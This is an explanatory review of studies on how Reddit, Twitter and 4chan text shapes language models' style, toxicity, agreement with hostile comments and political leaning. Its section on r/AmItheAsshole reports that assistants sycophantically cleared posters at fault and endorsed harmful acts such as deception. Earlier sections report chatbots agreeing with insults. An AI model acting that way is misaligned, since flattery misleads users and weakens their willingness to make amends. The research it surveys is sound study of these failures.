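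Models change their style by genre. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, used Biber's linguistic features to compare about 468,000 texts by people and 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The texts covered eight genres, including Reddit posts. The models received only a title and an instruction to write, for example, an abstract. Texts of the same genre generally resembled each other more than texts by the same author, human or machine. So a model's Reddit post is usually more like a person's Reddit post than like the model's own encyclopedia article.

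The imitation is imperfect, and the chat versions of the models tended to resemble each other more than they resembled people. Across all genres, nominalisations and contractions were among the features the models overused most. Biber's dimensions allow a text to combine the contractions of chat with the abstract nouns of a report, but people seldom write that way. The models also seldom opened a sentence with "well" or "anyway", which people do when they talk.

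In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had GPT-4o write tweets with the same topics and opinions as 11,000 human tweets about subjects such as abortion and Brexit. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets from 2019 and repeated the task. In the table, 0 means that the model's tweets and the human tweets had similar amounts of a feature. A score of +1 would mean that every model tweet had more of it than every human tweet, and −1 would mean the reverse.

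| Feature | Standard GPT-4o | GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | +0.92 | +0.05 |
| Length | +0.60 | +0.08 |
| Contractions | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| First-person pronouns | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Offensive words | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | +0.11 |

Standard GPT-4o put too many emojis, contractions and hashtags in its tweets. It also left out most of the mentions that show a tweet is addressed to somebody, so its tweets look like announcements, even though many human tweets are part of a conversation. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these differences, but it left too few hashtags.

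Two thousand tweets contain at most about 100,000 words, which is very little text for learning how people write on Twitter. GPT-4o had therefore probably learned most of that style in pretraining, and the fine-tuning made it the default again. But some habits in the table, such as writing shorter posts with fewer emojis, are simple enough that a model could learn them from a few hundred examples, whatever it had read before. Repeating the experiment on a model whose pretraining contained no social media would distinguish between the two explanations.

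A model can also pick up a style from the conversation in its prompt, with no further training. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave 16 models at least five turns of a conversation between two people and had them write the next reply. They measured how closely each reply matched the turn before it, and compared this with the reply that the human had given. For length, the measure is

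similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. A 30-word reply to a 10-word remark scores 0.5, and a 10-word reply scores 1.

The researchers tested each model on three collections of dialogue, giving 48 combinations. In 62.5% of these, the model matched the length of the previous turn significantly more closely than the human had, and in 79% it reused significantly more of that turn's words. Base models generally matched their context more than instruction-tuned models, which often behaved more like people. However, the instruction-tuned models repeated names too often.

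If the same holds for social media, a base model shown a thread of one-line jeers will tend to produce another one-line reply, and an assistant will do so less reliably. Blevins and colleagues didn't test this, because their dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and practice conversations by learners of English, which are tidier than a Reddit thread. They also measured only how closely a reply resembles the remark it answers, so their results can't show whether a model also picks up the site's manners.

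There is fair evidence that a prompt can bring out a social media style, but much less about where the model learned it. GPT-4o could have learned how tweets look from X, from news articles that quote tweets, or from both. The studies compare finished models whose training data is mostly secret, so they can't trace the style to one platform.

### Dialect and slang

A prompt can elicit only what a model has learned, and a single platform gives an uneven sample of English. Reddit threads, for example, contain little of how older people write to each other. A site may have few speakers of a regional or ethnic dialect, or those speakers may switch to standard English there because other users write in it.

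Filters can make a small share smaller. Suppose that 5% of a platform's text is in some dialect, and that a toxicity filter wrongly treats the dialect as rude and removes 40% of it, but only 10% of the rest. The dialect's share of the remaining text is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4%

which is about a third less than before. The Perspective API's tendency to overrate the toxicity of African-American English makes this a realistic concern for developers who filtered with it.

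Biber's 67 features would not reveal that a model had lost a dialect. They include contractions and pronouns but not the habitual "be" of African-American English, as in "she be working late", which means she often works late. A model could match the average Reddit comment on all 67 features and still never produce that form, or treat it as a mistake when a user writes it. To find out whether a model has learned a dialect, researchers have to count the dialect's own features in the model's output and test whether it interprets them correctly.

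Slang also goes out of date, and an archive contains none that appeared after its last post. Dawkins and colleagues used tweets from 2019 for fine-tuning. A model trained on those tweets might match the length and punctuation of current posts but use expressions that readers find old-fashioned.

The same abbreviation can mean different things in different communities. On Reddit, "OP" is the person who started the thread, while among gamers it means "overpowered". A model trained on examples of both can usually tell from the context which is meant. When the context is ambiguous, a model that learned most of its informal English from Reddit will probably assume the Reddit meaning. A model that repeats a user's slang may not understand it, since models readily reuse words from the previous turn.

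## Toxic replies and agreement with hostile comments

Early chat models trained on Reddit often agreed with hostile comments, and they also wrote insults of their own. If someone insults a group of people and a chatbot answers "I know, right?", it has agreed with the insult, but a filter that only looks for swear words would miss the reply.

### Agreeing with offensive comments

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019 and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each add a reply to every thread. Five paid raters read each thread and judged whether each comment was offensive, meaning rude or disrespectful toward a person or group, and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward each earlier comment.

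When people replied to offensive comments, 42% of their replies agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of their replies to safe comments. Both models showed a weaker form of this tendency and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

The sample isn't typical of Reddit. Offensive comments are rare in random threads, so the researchers took half of the threads from subreddits known for them, and chose half of the threads because a classifier had flagged the last comment. The category of offensive comments is also broad. In one offensive thread from a later test, basketball fans insult a player for faking fouls, and agreeing with them is very different from agreeing with a racist.

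The raters agreed only weakly about stance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.42 for offensiveness and only 0.22 for stance. Pairs of raters gave the same stance label 85% of the time, but most replies were neutral, so their labels would often match by chance.

A reply counted as agreeing if just two of the five raters said so. Suppose each rater independently mistakes a neutral reply for agreement 10% of the time. The chance that at least two of five make this mistake is

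1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%

so the rule could noticeably inflate the number of agreeing replies. It would do so for safe comments too, which makes it an unlikely explanation for a threefold gap. The researchers also compared the labels for 40 threads with those of a careful in-house rater, and they matched well.

The researchers' prompt introduced the text as a conversation "between multiple people on Reddit", so GPT-3 was imitating Reddit users, and its replies don't show how it would have answered a customer. They are evidence that it had learned how Reddit users behave, even though OpenAI didn't list Reddit posts among its sources. DialoGPT had no such prompt, but it had trained almost entirely on Reddit threads.

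### When people who disagree stay silent

Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that 1,000 people read a safe comment and 1,000 read an offensive one, and that 100 readers of each comment agree with it.

| | Readers | Share who reply | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe comment, readers who agree | 100 | 2% | 2 |
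| Safe comment, everyone else | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Offensive comment, readers who agree | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| Offensive comment, everyone else | 900 | 1% | 9 |

Two of the 20 replies to the safe comment agree with it, or 10%. For the offensive comment the figure is six out of 15, or 40%, although it has no more supporters. In general,

odds of agreement among replies = odds among readers × (reply rate of those who agree / reply rate of the rest)

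In this example the odds among readers are 1 to 9 and the second factor is 6, which gives odds of 6 to 9.

The 900 people who did not reply leave no text for a model to learn from. Next-token training teaches a model what people write when they reply. A chatbot has to answer every message, including those most people would have ignored, and its answers resemble those of the minority who chose to respond.

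Offensive comments may also gather in communities whose members share the opinion behind them. More readers would then agree, and the reply rates needn't differ. The data can't separate the two explanations because nobody recorded who read a comment without replying. The researchers also ran their own classifiers over 5 million more threads and found that users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones in each of six months. Those classifiers were poor at recognising agreement, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

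Open disagreement was rare in the 2,000 threads, and agreement was about four times as common. Training on threads like these would give a model many more examples of agreement than of open disagreement, despite Reddit's reputation for argument.

### Why removing swear words wasn't enough

DialoGPT's developers had tried to prevent offensive replies by removing threads that contained offensive phrases from its training data. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained a word from the researchers' list of profanities, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users'. But 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies were still offensive, including personal attacks without profanity and agreement with someone else's insult. GPT-3 produced more offensive replies, 389. DialoGPT's lower count may be partly due to the filter, but about a quarter of its replies made no sense in context, twice GPT-3's share,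 and such replies are less likely to offend.

A filter that looks for phrases can remove an insult together with the reply to it, but it will miss a reply such as "exactly this" when the insult it agrees with uses ordinary words.

The researchers then tried to repair DialoGPT by training it further on replies that their classifiers had labelled both safe and neutral. Two people judged the models' replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The comparison included BlenderBot, which had been fine-tuned on polite conversations between paid workers.

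| Replies to offensive comments | Plausible | Agree | Disagree | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65% | 21% | 7% | 26% |
| DialoGPT trained on safe, neutral replies | 77% | 17% | 8% | 18% |
| BlenderBot | 91% | 26% | 14% | 14% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive model but agreed with hostile comments most often, often with openings such as "I know right?". It agreed in only 12 more threads than DialoGPT, which could be chance, but training on polite conversations clearly hadn't stopped it from agreeing. BlenderBot also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT. It was larger and wrote more sensible replies, and a reply has to make sense to count as agreeing or disagreeing.

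In a separate automatic test, training DialoGPT on replies selected only for safety cut its offensive replies from 30% to 16% but raised agreement from 14% to 18%. Agreement fell only when the researchers also selected for neutrality. A developer who wants a model to object to insults would need examples of people objecting, but the researchers left disagreement out of this experiment because their classifiers had confidently identified only about 10,000 disagreeing replies.

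### Two kinds of political argument

In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 1,400 political posts from r/ChangeMyView, on about 2,900 Twitter replies to members of Congress, and on both together. They then gave each model keywords from other posts and asked it to write political arguments.

The paper's averages don't match its abstract, which describes the Reddit-tuned model as safer and the model tuned on both platforms as more toxic. In the table, toxicity and respect are Perspective API scores, and the last two columns rate how strongly a text agrees or disagrees with another viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 12.

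| Text | Toxicity | Respect | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView, people | 0.180 | 0.582 | 2.08 | 7.86 |
| r/ChangeMyView, tuned model | 0.210 | 0.520 | 1.62 | 7.72 |
| Replies to Congress, people | 0.194 | 0.381 | 0.62 | 8.06 |
| Replies to Congress, tuned model | 0.180 | 0.348 | 0.74 | 8.22 |
| Both, people | 0.187 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 7.96 |
| Both, tuned model | 0.176 | 0.440 | 1.24 | 7.77 |

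The Reddit-tuned model has the highest toxicity of the three and the model tuned on both platforms has the lowest, but the differences are tiny. The paper gives the rise from 0.180 to 0.210 an effect size of 0.8, which would be large. However, the standard deviations in the same table are about 0.15, so the effect size should be only about 0.2 (0.03 / 0.15). It is safer to conclude that the three models were about equally toxic. The breakdown by type does favour Reddit, since Churina and Jaidka report that the Twitter-tuned model made the most personal attacks.

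The models' respect scores track those of their source platforms much more closely than their toxicity scores do. People replying to Congress scored far lower on respect than people on r/ChangeMyView, and models tuned on the two groups' posts reproduced most of that gap. A model can therefore pick up a platform's contemptuous tone without scoring higher on toxicity.

The stance scores changed the most. When the researchers only prompted GPT-3.5 to write for either platform, its disagreement scores were 0.9 for Reddit and 1.8 for Twitter. After they fine-tuned it on a few thousand posts, the scores were about 8 for both platforms, close to those of the people in the training text.

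Neither source is representative of its platform, though. Commenters on r/ChangeMyView are expected to disagree with the original post, and people who reply to a member of Congress on Twitter are often angry. Comparing a model tuned on a gardening subreddit with one tuned on Twitter replies to a footballer's wedding photo might reverse the ranking.

The experiment also lacks a copy of GPT-3.5 tuned on neutral text for comparison. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned six small assistants on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The share of toxic outputs rose in five of the six. In Google's Gemma-2B it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, above the 5.0% for the version that had never had safety training. Some of the hostility in a model tuned on a platform's posts may therefore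 come from fine-tuning weakening its safety training rather than from the posts.

### Six communities and one notorious board

The choice of community can affect toxicity more than the small differences in Churina and Jaidka's results suggest. In *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, Wald and Pfahler (2023) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, on six datasets, each with 1.5 to 2.8 million post-comment pairs. Four datasets came from Reddit and two from religious forums. They asked each model about 15 social groups, with prompts such as "What do you think about…?", and scored 13,300 answers per model with the toxicity classifier Detoxify.

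| GPT-Neo after training on | Average toxicity | About rich people | About gay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| ChristianChat, a Christian forum | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Ummah, a Muslim forum | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Posts about COVID-19 from all of Reddit | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Cryptocurrency subreddits | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| r/NoNewNormal, against pandemic measures | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
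| r/WallStreetBets, about stock trading | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The first column is the unweighted average over the 15 groups. All six models were trained for two passes over text in the same format, so differences between them mostly reflect what the communities wrote. The score for r/WallStreetBets is almost three times that for general Reddit posts about COVID-19 and twice that for r/NoNewNormal, which Reddit has since banned. A developer who knows only that a model was trained on "Reddit" can't tell which of these results to expect.

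Part of the r/WallStreetBets score comes from slang. Its members call each other "retard" as a nickname, and the model trained on their posts does the same. Detoxify can't distinguish this use from an insult. The researchers also warn that Detoxify treats the word "gay" as toxic in itself, so a model gets a higher score just for repeating it from the prompt. This probably explains why even the original GPT-Neo scored worst on prompts about gay people.

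The ChristianChat model was as mild in tone as the original, but it wrote much more positively about Christians than about Muslims, with average sentiment scores of 0.32 and 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap between the two scores was 0.13 in the original model, and training on the forum's posts widened it to 0.24. Training on the Muslim forum narrowed it to 0.03.

The best-known model of this kind is GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, 4chan's anonymous political board, which is known for racism and extremism. The model picked up the board's tone, including its slurs and nihilism. Kilcher then let it post on /pol/ without revealing that it was a machine, and most users who argued with it didn't notice. Hugging Face, where he had shared the model, blocked downloads, and more than 300 people signed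 a petition condemning what he had done.

GPT-4chan was a stunt with no control group, so it adds little evidence about how much text from a hostile community it takes to make a model toxic. It did show that one person could train a respectable open model to convincingly imitate a member of such a community.

### Adding 4chan posts to pretraining

GPT-4chan was trained on 4chan posts at the end of its training, so no later training reduced their effect. An assistant goes through post-training after it has been trained on such posts. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some toxic text can be useful in this case.

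The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on the same 20 billion tokens of web pages from C4, plus a share of 4chan posts that rose in steps from model to model, up to 25% of the mix. They trained each model twice to reduce the role of chance, then applied several methods for making the models less toxic.

One was a prompt asking for respectful language. Another was steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers find a direction v in the activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and push the activations h away from it:

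new activations = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the push. The difficulty is that a model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. If some harmless concept overlaps with v by 0.9, a push of 10 units shifts that concept by 9, and the writing suffers. If the overlap is 0.3, it shifts by only 3. In a toy model with 12 features in four dimensions, the researchers found that a feature overlapped less with others when it appeared more often in the training data. They reasoned that a model that has seen very little toxic text stores the concept badly, which makes it hard to remove cleanly.

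The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training mix was 10% 4chan. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two prompt sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The loss is for ordinary web text, and lower is better.

| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | RealToxicity | Loss | With 4chan: ToxiGen | RealToxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
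| Polite prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model clearly more toxic. With any of the treatments, however, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one trained without it. The benefit was greatest for steering and preference training, and small for training on example answers. Under steering, it peaked at about 10% 4chan data and shrank when the researchers added more.

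The lowest toxicity scores belong to a model that writes much worse after steering. Its loss of 3.23 means that its uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely ones, up from 14 before steering. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). With weak steering, the 4chan model is less toxic than the clean model on both sets, and its loss barely increases.

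Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to break their safeguards. Under strong steering, 46% of the prompts succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. With so few prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

These doses are much larger than a developer would get from an ordinary platform. Reddit supplies 2.9% of Dolma's tokens. Even if 9% of that text were toxic, the rate Avalle and colleagues found for Reddit news threads, toxic Reddit text would make up only about 0.3% of the corpus. The smallest dose in this experiment was 5%. The results cast doubt on removing every hostile post, but they don't show that leaving Reddit unfiltered would help.

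### What filtering costs

The usual argument for filtering toxic text out of training data is that a model can't easily repeat what it has never read, and the main objection is that it can't easily recognise it either. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested both claims in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took a nearly finished 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that Dolma's toxicity filter would have rejected.

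The model trained on these documents produced more toxic text than the original and was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Another copy, trained only on harmless sentences from Reddit, was no better at recognising toxicity than a model with no extra Reddit text. Learning Reddit's style alone didn't help, so filtering the insults out of Reddit data also removes the improvement in recognising toxicity.

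The researchers also found a way to avoid most of the trade-off. They left the toxic sentences in the documents but calculated the pretraining loss by summing −log p over only the harmless tokens. The model still uses the insult as context for predicting what follows, but it isn't trained to predict the insult itself. Compared with a model trained in the ordinary way on the same documents, it recognized toxic text better and produced much less of it. The advantage remained after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

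If the training documents were whole threads and the developer masked the insults in the training loss, a model could learn how people respond to insults without learning to write them. It would still learn to agree with insults unless the developer also masked the agreeing replies, and Baheti and colleagues' experience suggests that a classifier would miss many of those.

Li and colleagues cite an earlier study by Longpre and colleagues, who found that toxicity filtering also made models worse at answering questions in most subject areas. Another drawback of filters based on the Perspective API is that they remove harmless writing by some groups.

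A model that has learned to write insults depends on later training to suppress them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further training on selected text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but that some prompts still led them to produce toxic text. The Gemma-2B result suggests that the problem remains, since a user can undo much of the safety training with ordinary instructions and no bad intent.

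Whether to keep toxic text in the training data therefore depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs its own chatbot can apply a polite prompt or steering to every answer, and may gain from keeping some. Someone who releases the parameters can't make users do either, and so has a stronger reason to filter out toxic text or mask the loss on it. All the experiments on pretraining data used models with about a billion parameters, so the best amount of toxic text for a large model is unknown.

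### Reddit's verdicts and the assistants' verdicts

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with fixed abbreviations such as YTA ("You're the Asshole") and NTA ("Not the Asshole"), which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists in full. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a collection of more than 7 million such verdicts. These verdicts make the subreddit a convenient test of interpersonal stance, because researchers can find cases where commenters disagreed with the poster and check whether an assistant does too.

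*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight assistants on posts whose top comment blamed the poster. On average, the assistants disagreed with that comment and cleared the poster in 42% of cases, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. In one post, the poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top comment pointed out that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

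In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested 11 assistants on 2,000 posts where Reddit had blamed the poster. On average, the assistants cleared the poster in 51% of them. This figure alone doesn't prove flattery, because a model that tossed a coin would clear half of the posters, and every mistake on these posts counts as leniency. The other tests make flattery the more likely explanation. In response to general requests for advice, the assistants endorsed what the asker had done far more often than people did, who endorsed it 39% of the time. The assistants also endorsed 47% of the statements describing harmful acts such as deceiving someone.

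*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, as published in *Science* (2026), reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford University (2026), the comparison covers the general advice and the Reddit posts.

Post-training is a likely source of this behaviour. In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned participants to flattering or more critical responses about a conflict. People who got the flattering responses became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated those responses about 9% higher in quality. Developers who train on such ratings will reward agreement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that preference datasets used in post-training already reward it.

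The assistants had probably been trained on plenty of r/AmItheAsshole. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts from the subreddit to remove its typical language, then asked the same model three times whether each post came from there. The model linked all but 7.2% of the posts to the subreddit at least once. This doesn't prove that it had memorised them, because it may associate any domestic quarrel with the subreddit. Still, a model can evidently be very familiar with the subreddit without adopting its readers' bluntness. That fits the findings on writing style, where post-training also pushed assistants away from what base models do.

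Reddit's verdicts aren't a neutral standard. They come from people who chose to comment, and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* cites research in which male and older posters were more likely to get negative responses. An assistant that disagrees with the top comment may therefore sometimes be right. But the comparison does show that, given the same account of a quarrel, Reddit's readers were more willing than the assistants to tell the writer when they saw fault.

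An assistant that agrees with a hostile comment today may have learned to do so from threads in which mostly supporters replied, or it may have learned in post-training to please whoever is talking to it. Researchers could tell which by showing an assistant the same comment twice, once as the user's own opinion and once as something the user found online. If the assistant agrees only when the opinion is the user's, the post-training explanation is better. If it agrees both times, it may have kept the habit it learned from the threads.

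## How political leaning is passed on

Researchers have tested whether a model takes on the politics of its training text by training some copies of a model on left-wing posts and others on right-wing posts, then asking each copy the same questions. The copies usually moved toward the side that wrote the posts. These experiments show that a leaning can be passed on, but not what an ordinary sample of a platform would do, because the researchers chose the posts for their partisanship.

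### Left-wing and right-wing Reddit

The best-known experiment dates from before chatbots were common. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. They trained copies of each on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, from both Reddit and news sites. For Reddit, they used published lists of left- and right-leaning subreddits and treated subreddits that aren't about politics as the centre. After a classifier removed hateful posts, each Reddit collection contained 800,000 to 950,000 posts, or about 33 to 47 million tokens.

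The researchers measured leaning with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire in which people rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements, such as "the rich are too highly taxed". The answers produce a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support" with those of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another program classified whether the response agreed with it.

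Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. Left-wing Reddit text caused the largest shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small.

| Average change in RoBERTa's score | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Economic | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that social media has more influence on social values and news has more on economic ones, but in their figures Reddit moved both scores more than news did. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the largest shift. A 6-point change in one of the three Reddit runs would by itself give an average of 2, so leftward and rightward shifts may partly cancel out in the reported average of 1.60.

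The researchers also tried to make RoBERTa extremely partisan by training it for longer and on more partisan text. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score never came close to either end of the scale. Models trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 mostly ended up further from the centre than those trained on earlier text, which fits the view that American politics had become more polarised. But the later Reddit collections were also larger (558,000 left-wing posts compared with 238,000), which could explain some of the difference.

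The leaning slightly affected other tasks too. When the researchers turned their RoBERTa copies into hate-speech detectors, the copy trained on left-wing Reddit scored 89.8 at detecting hatred of Black people and 85.1 at detecting hatred of white people. The copy trained on right-wing Reddit scored 88.0 and 86.9. The researchers report that right-leaning models are generally better at detecting hatred of dominant groups, but the right-wing Reddit copy was the worst of the four partisan copies at detecting hatred of men.

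### Partisan tweets

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans. They classed users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. This leaves out everyone who follows politicians from both parties, and most people who follow none.

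The researchers had each copy complete phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times and scored how positive the completions were. They used the scores to predict which party's voters felt more warmly toward 30 public figures and social groups. On average, about 29 of the 30 predictions matched a national survey. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" for the Democratic copy and "liar" for the Republican one.

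This result is weaker than it seems. Averaging the sentiment of the tweets that mention each name, without using a language model, got 28 of the 30 right. About two-thirds of the models' completions also appeared in the training tweets, so the models were often repeating their training data. The test measures feelings about people and groups, which are only loosely related to policy stances.

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues trained 12 models on the same tweets and had them write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Before this training, the odds that a "They are" sentence was negative were 1.82 times the odds for a "We are" sentence. After training, they were 6.5 times the odds for a "We are" sentence. If 20% of a model's "We are" sentences are negative, a ratio of 1.82 means that about 31% of its "They are" sentences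 are negative, and a ratio of 6.5 means that about 62% are. The odds that a "We are" sentence was positive also rose relative to those for a "They are" sentence, from 1.86 times to 4.61 times.

The prompts never name the other party. Some completions do, such as "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", but "they" could be anyone, so the result shows hostility toward outsiders in general. Twitter users may also complain about "them" whatever their politics, and the researchers didn't train a copy on non-political tweets for comparison.

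In another test, researchers removed the positive sentences about "we" and the negative sentences about "they" from the tweets, and trained GPT-2 on the rest. Its bias stayed at about the original level or below it. The remaining tweets still had the length and style of tweets, so the increase in bias after training on the full set came mainly from what people wrote about their own side and the other one.

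### Posts as answers to questions

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) found that the format of posts affects how much of their politics a model picks up. The study used right-wing posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and left-wing posts from subreddits that support the Democrats. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, discarded posts that didn't express the intended ideology, leaving about 9,000 from Truth Social and 11,000 from Reddit.

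In *PoliTune*, training on unstructured posts did little to move the target model toward the intended side. The researchers then had Llama 3 70B write an instruction that each post could answer, and training on these pairs moved Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in the intended direction. If this holds more generally, a corpus of whole threads, where replies follow the questions they answer, may pass on more of a site's politics than one made of single posts, but *PoliTune* didn't test real threads.

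In another version of the data, Llama 3 70B wrote the answers as well, using the posts only as a starting point. That version produced more coherent partisans, but it is evidence about training on a language model's text, not on text from Reddit or Truth Social. The scoring was also rough. GPT-4 rated answers to five prompts. Two were identical, and most were direct questions about the model's ideology or about well-known politicians. After training on the left-wing Reddit data, Mistral described itself as "a libertarian".

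The experiment can't compare the two platforms either, because every right-wing post came from one and every left-wing post from the other. Selecting only posts that fit an ideology also removes the jokes, small talk and disagreement that make up much of any site. By Törnberg's survey estimates, Republicans had only a modest lead even in political posts on X in 2024, so an unselected sample would contain plenty of posts from both sides.

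### Newer models and narrower text

Newer models can pick up a political leaning from very little text, even if it isn't openly partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 200 economics questions with answers. The answers were right-leaning for one copy, left-leaning for another and balanced for the third, all in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians.

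The left-leaning answers moved the model left, and the right-leaning ones moved it right on most subjects tested, including some that never came up in training, such as criminal justice. The same effect appeared in Google's Gemma 3. Putting five of the examples in the original GPT-4.1's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but less far.

Their most extreme examples are harder to interpret. The researchers wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-left views and had a model score the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.11, the copy trained on left-leaning economics 0.37, and the copy trained on right-leaning economics 0.31. A change in leaning can't explain why training on right-leaning answers also raised the score, so fine-tuning probably weakened the model's safety training too.

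Claude Opus 4 wrote most of the training answers, so these results aren't evidence about any platform. But they suggest that a site's slant on one subject could affect a model's answers on others, so deleting political threads might not remove all of the site's political influence on the model. Graham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Terry, who found that training on preferences about sports teams disturbed a model's political answers.

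### Problems with political questionnaires

Feng and colleagues and Agiza and colleagues both relied on the Political Compass Test, which was made for people. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the test to ten models and found that many did not choose any of the four permitted answers. Three of the four GPT models never chose one, and the fourth did so once. Most earlier researchers had therefore added an instruction to choose one. Röttger and colleagues tried such instructions too, including a warning that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose.

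The answers also depended on small changes in the prompt's wording. GPT-3.5's economic and social scores were −1.5 and −1.9 when it was asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when it was told to "state" its opinion. Across ten such wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

Changing one verb moved GPT-3.5's social score by 2.5 points, more than the average change that either Reddit or news produced in RoBERTa. The comparison is rough because the models differ and because Feng and colleagues used the same wording before and after training. They also tried other wordings and found the results moderately stable. Small shifts on this test mean little without such checks.

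The direction of the political leaning was more reliable than its size. GPT-3.5 and Mistral both stayed on the libertarian left whatever the wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing earlier research in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires.

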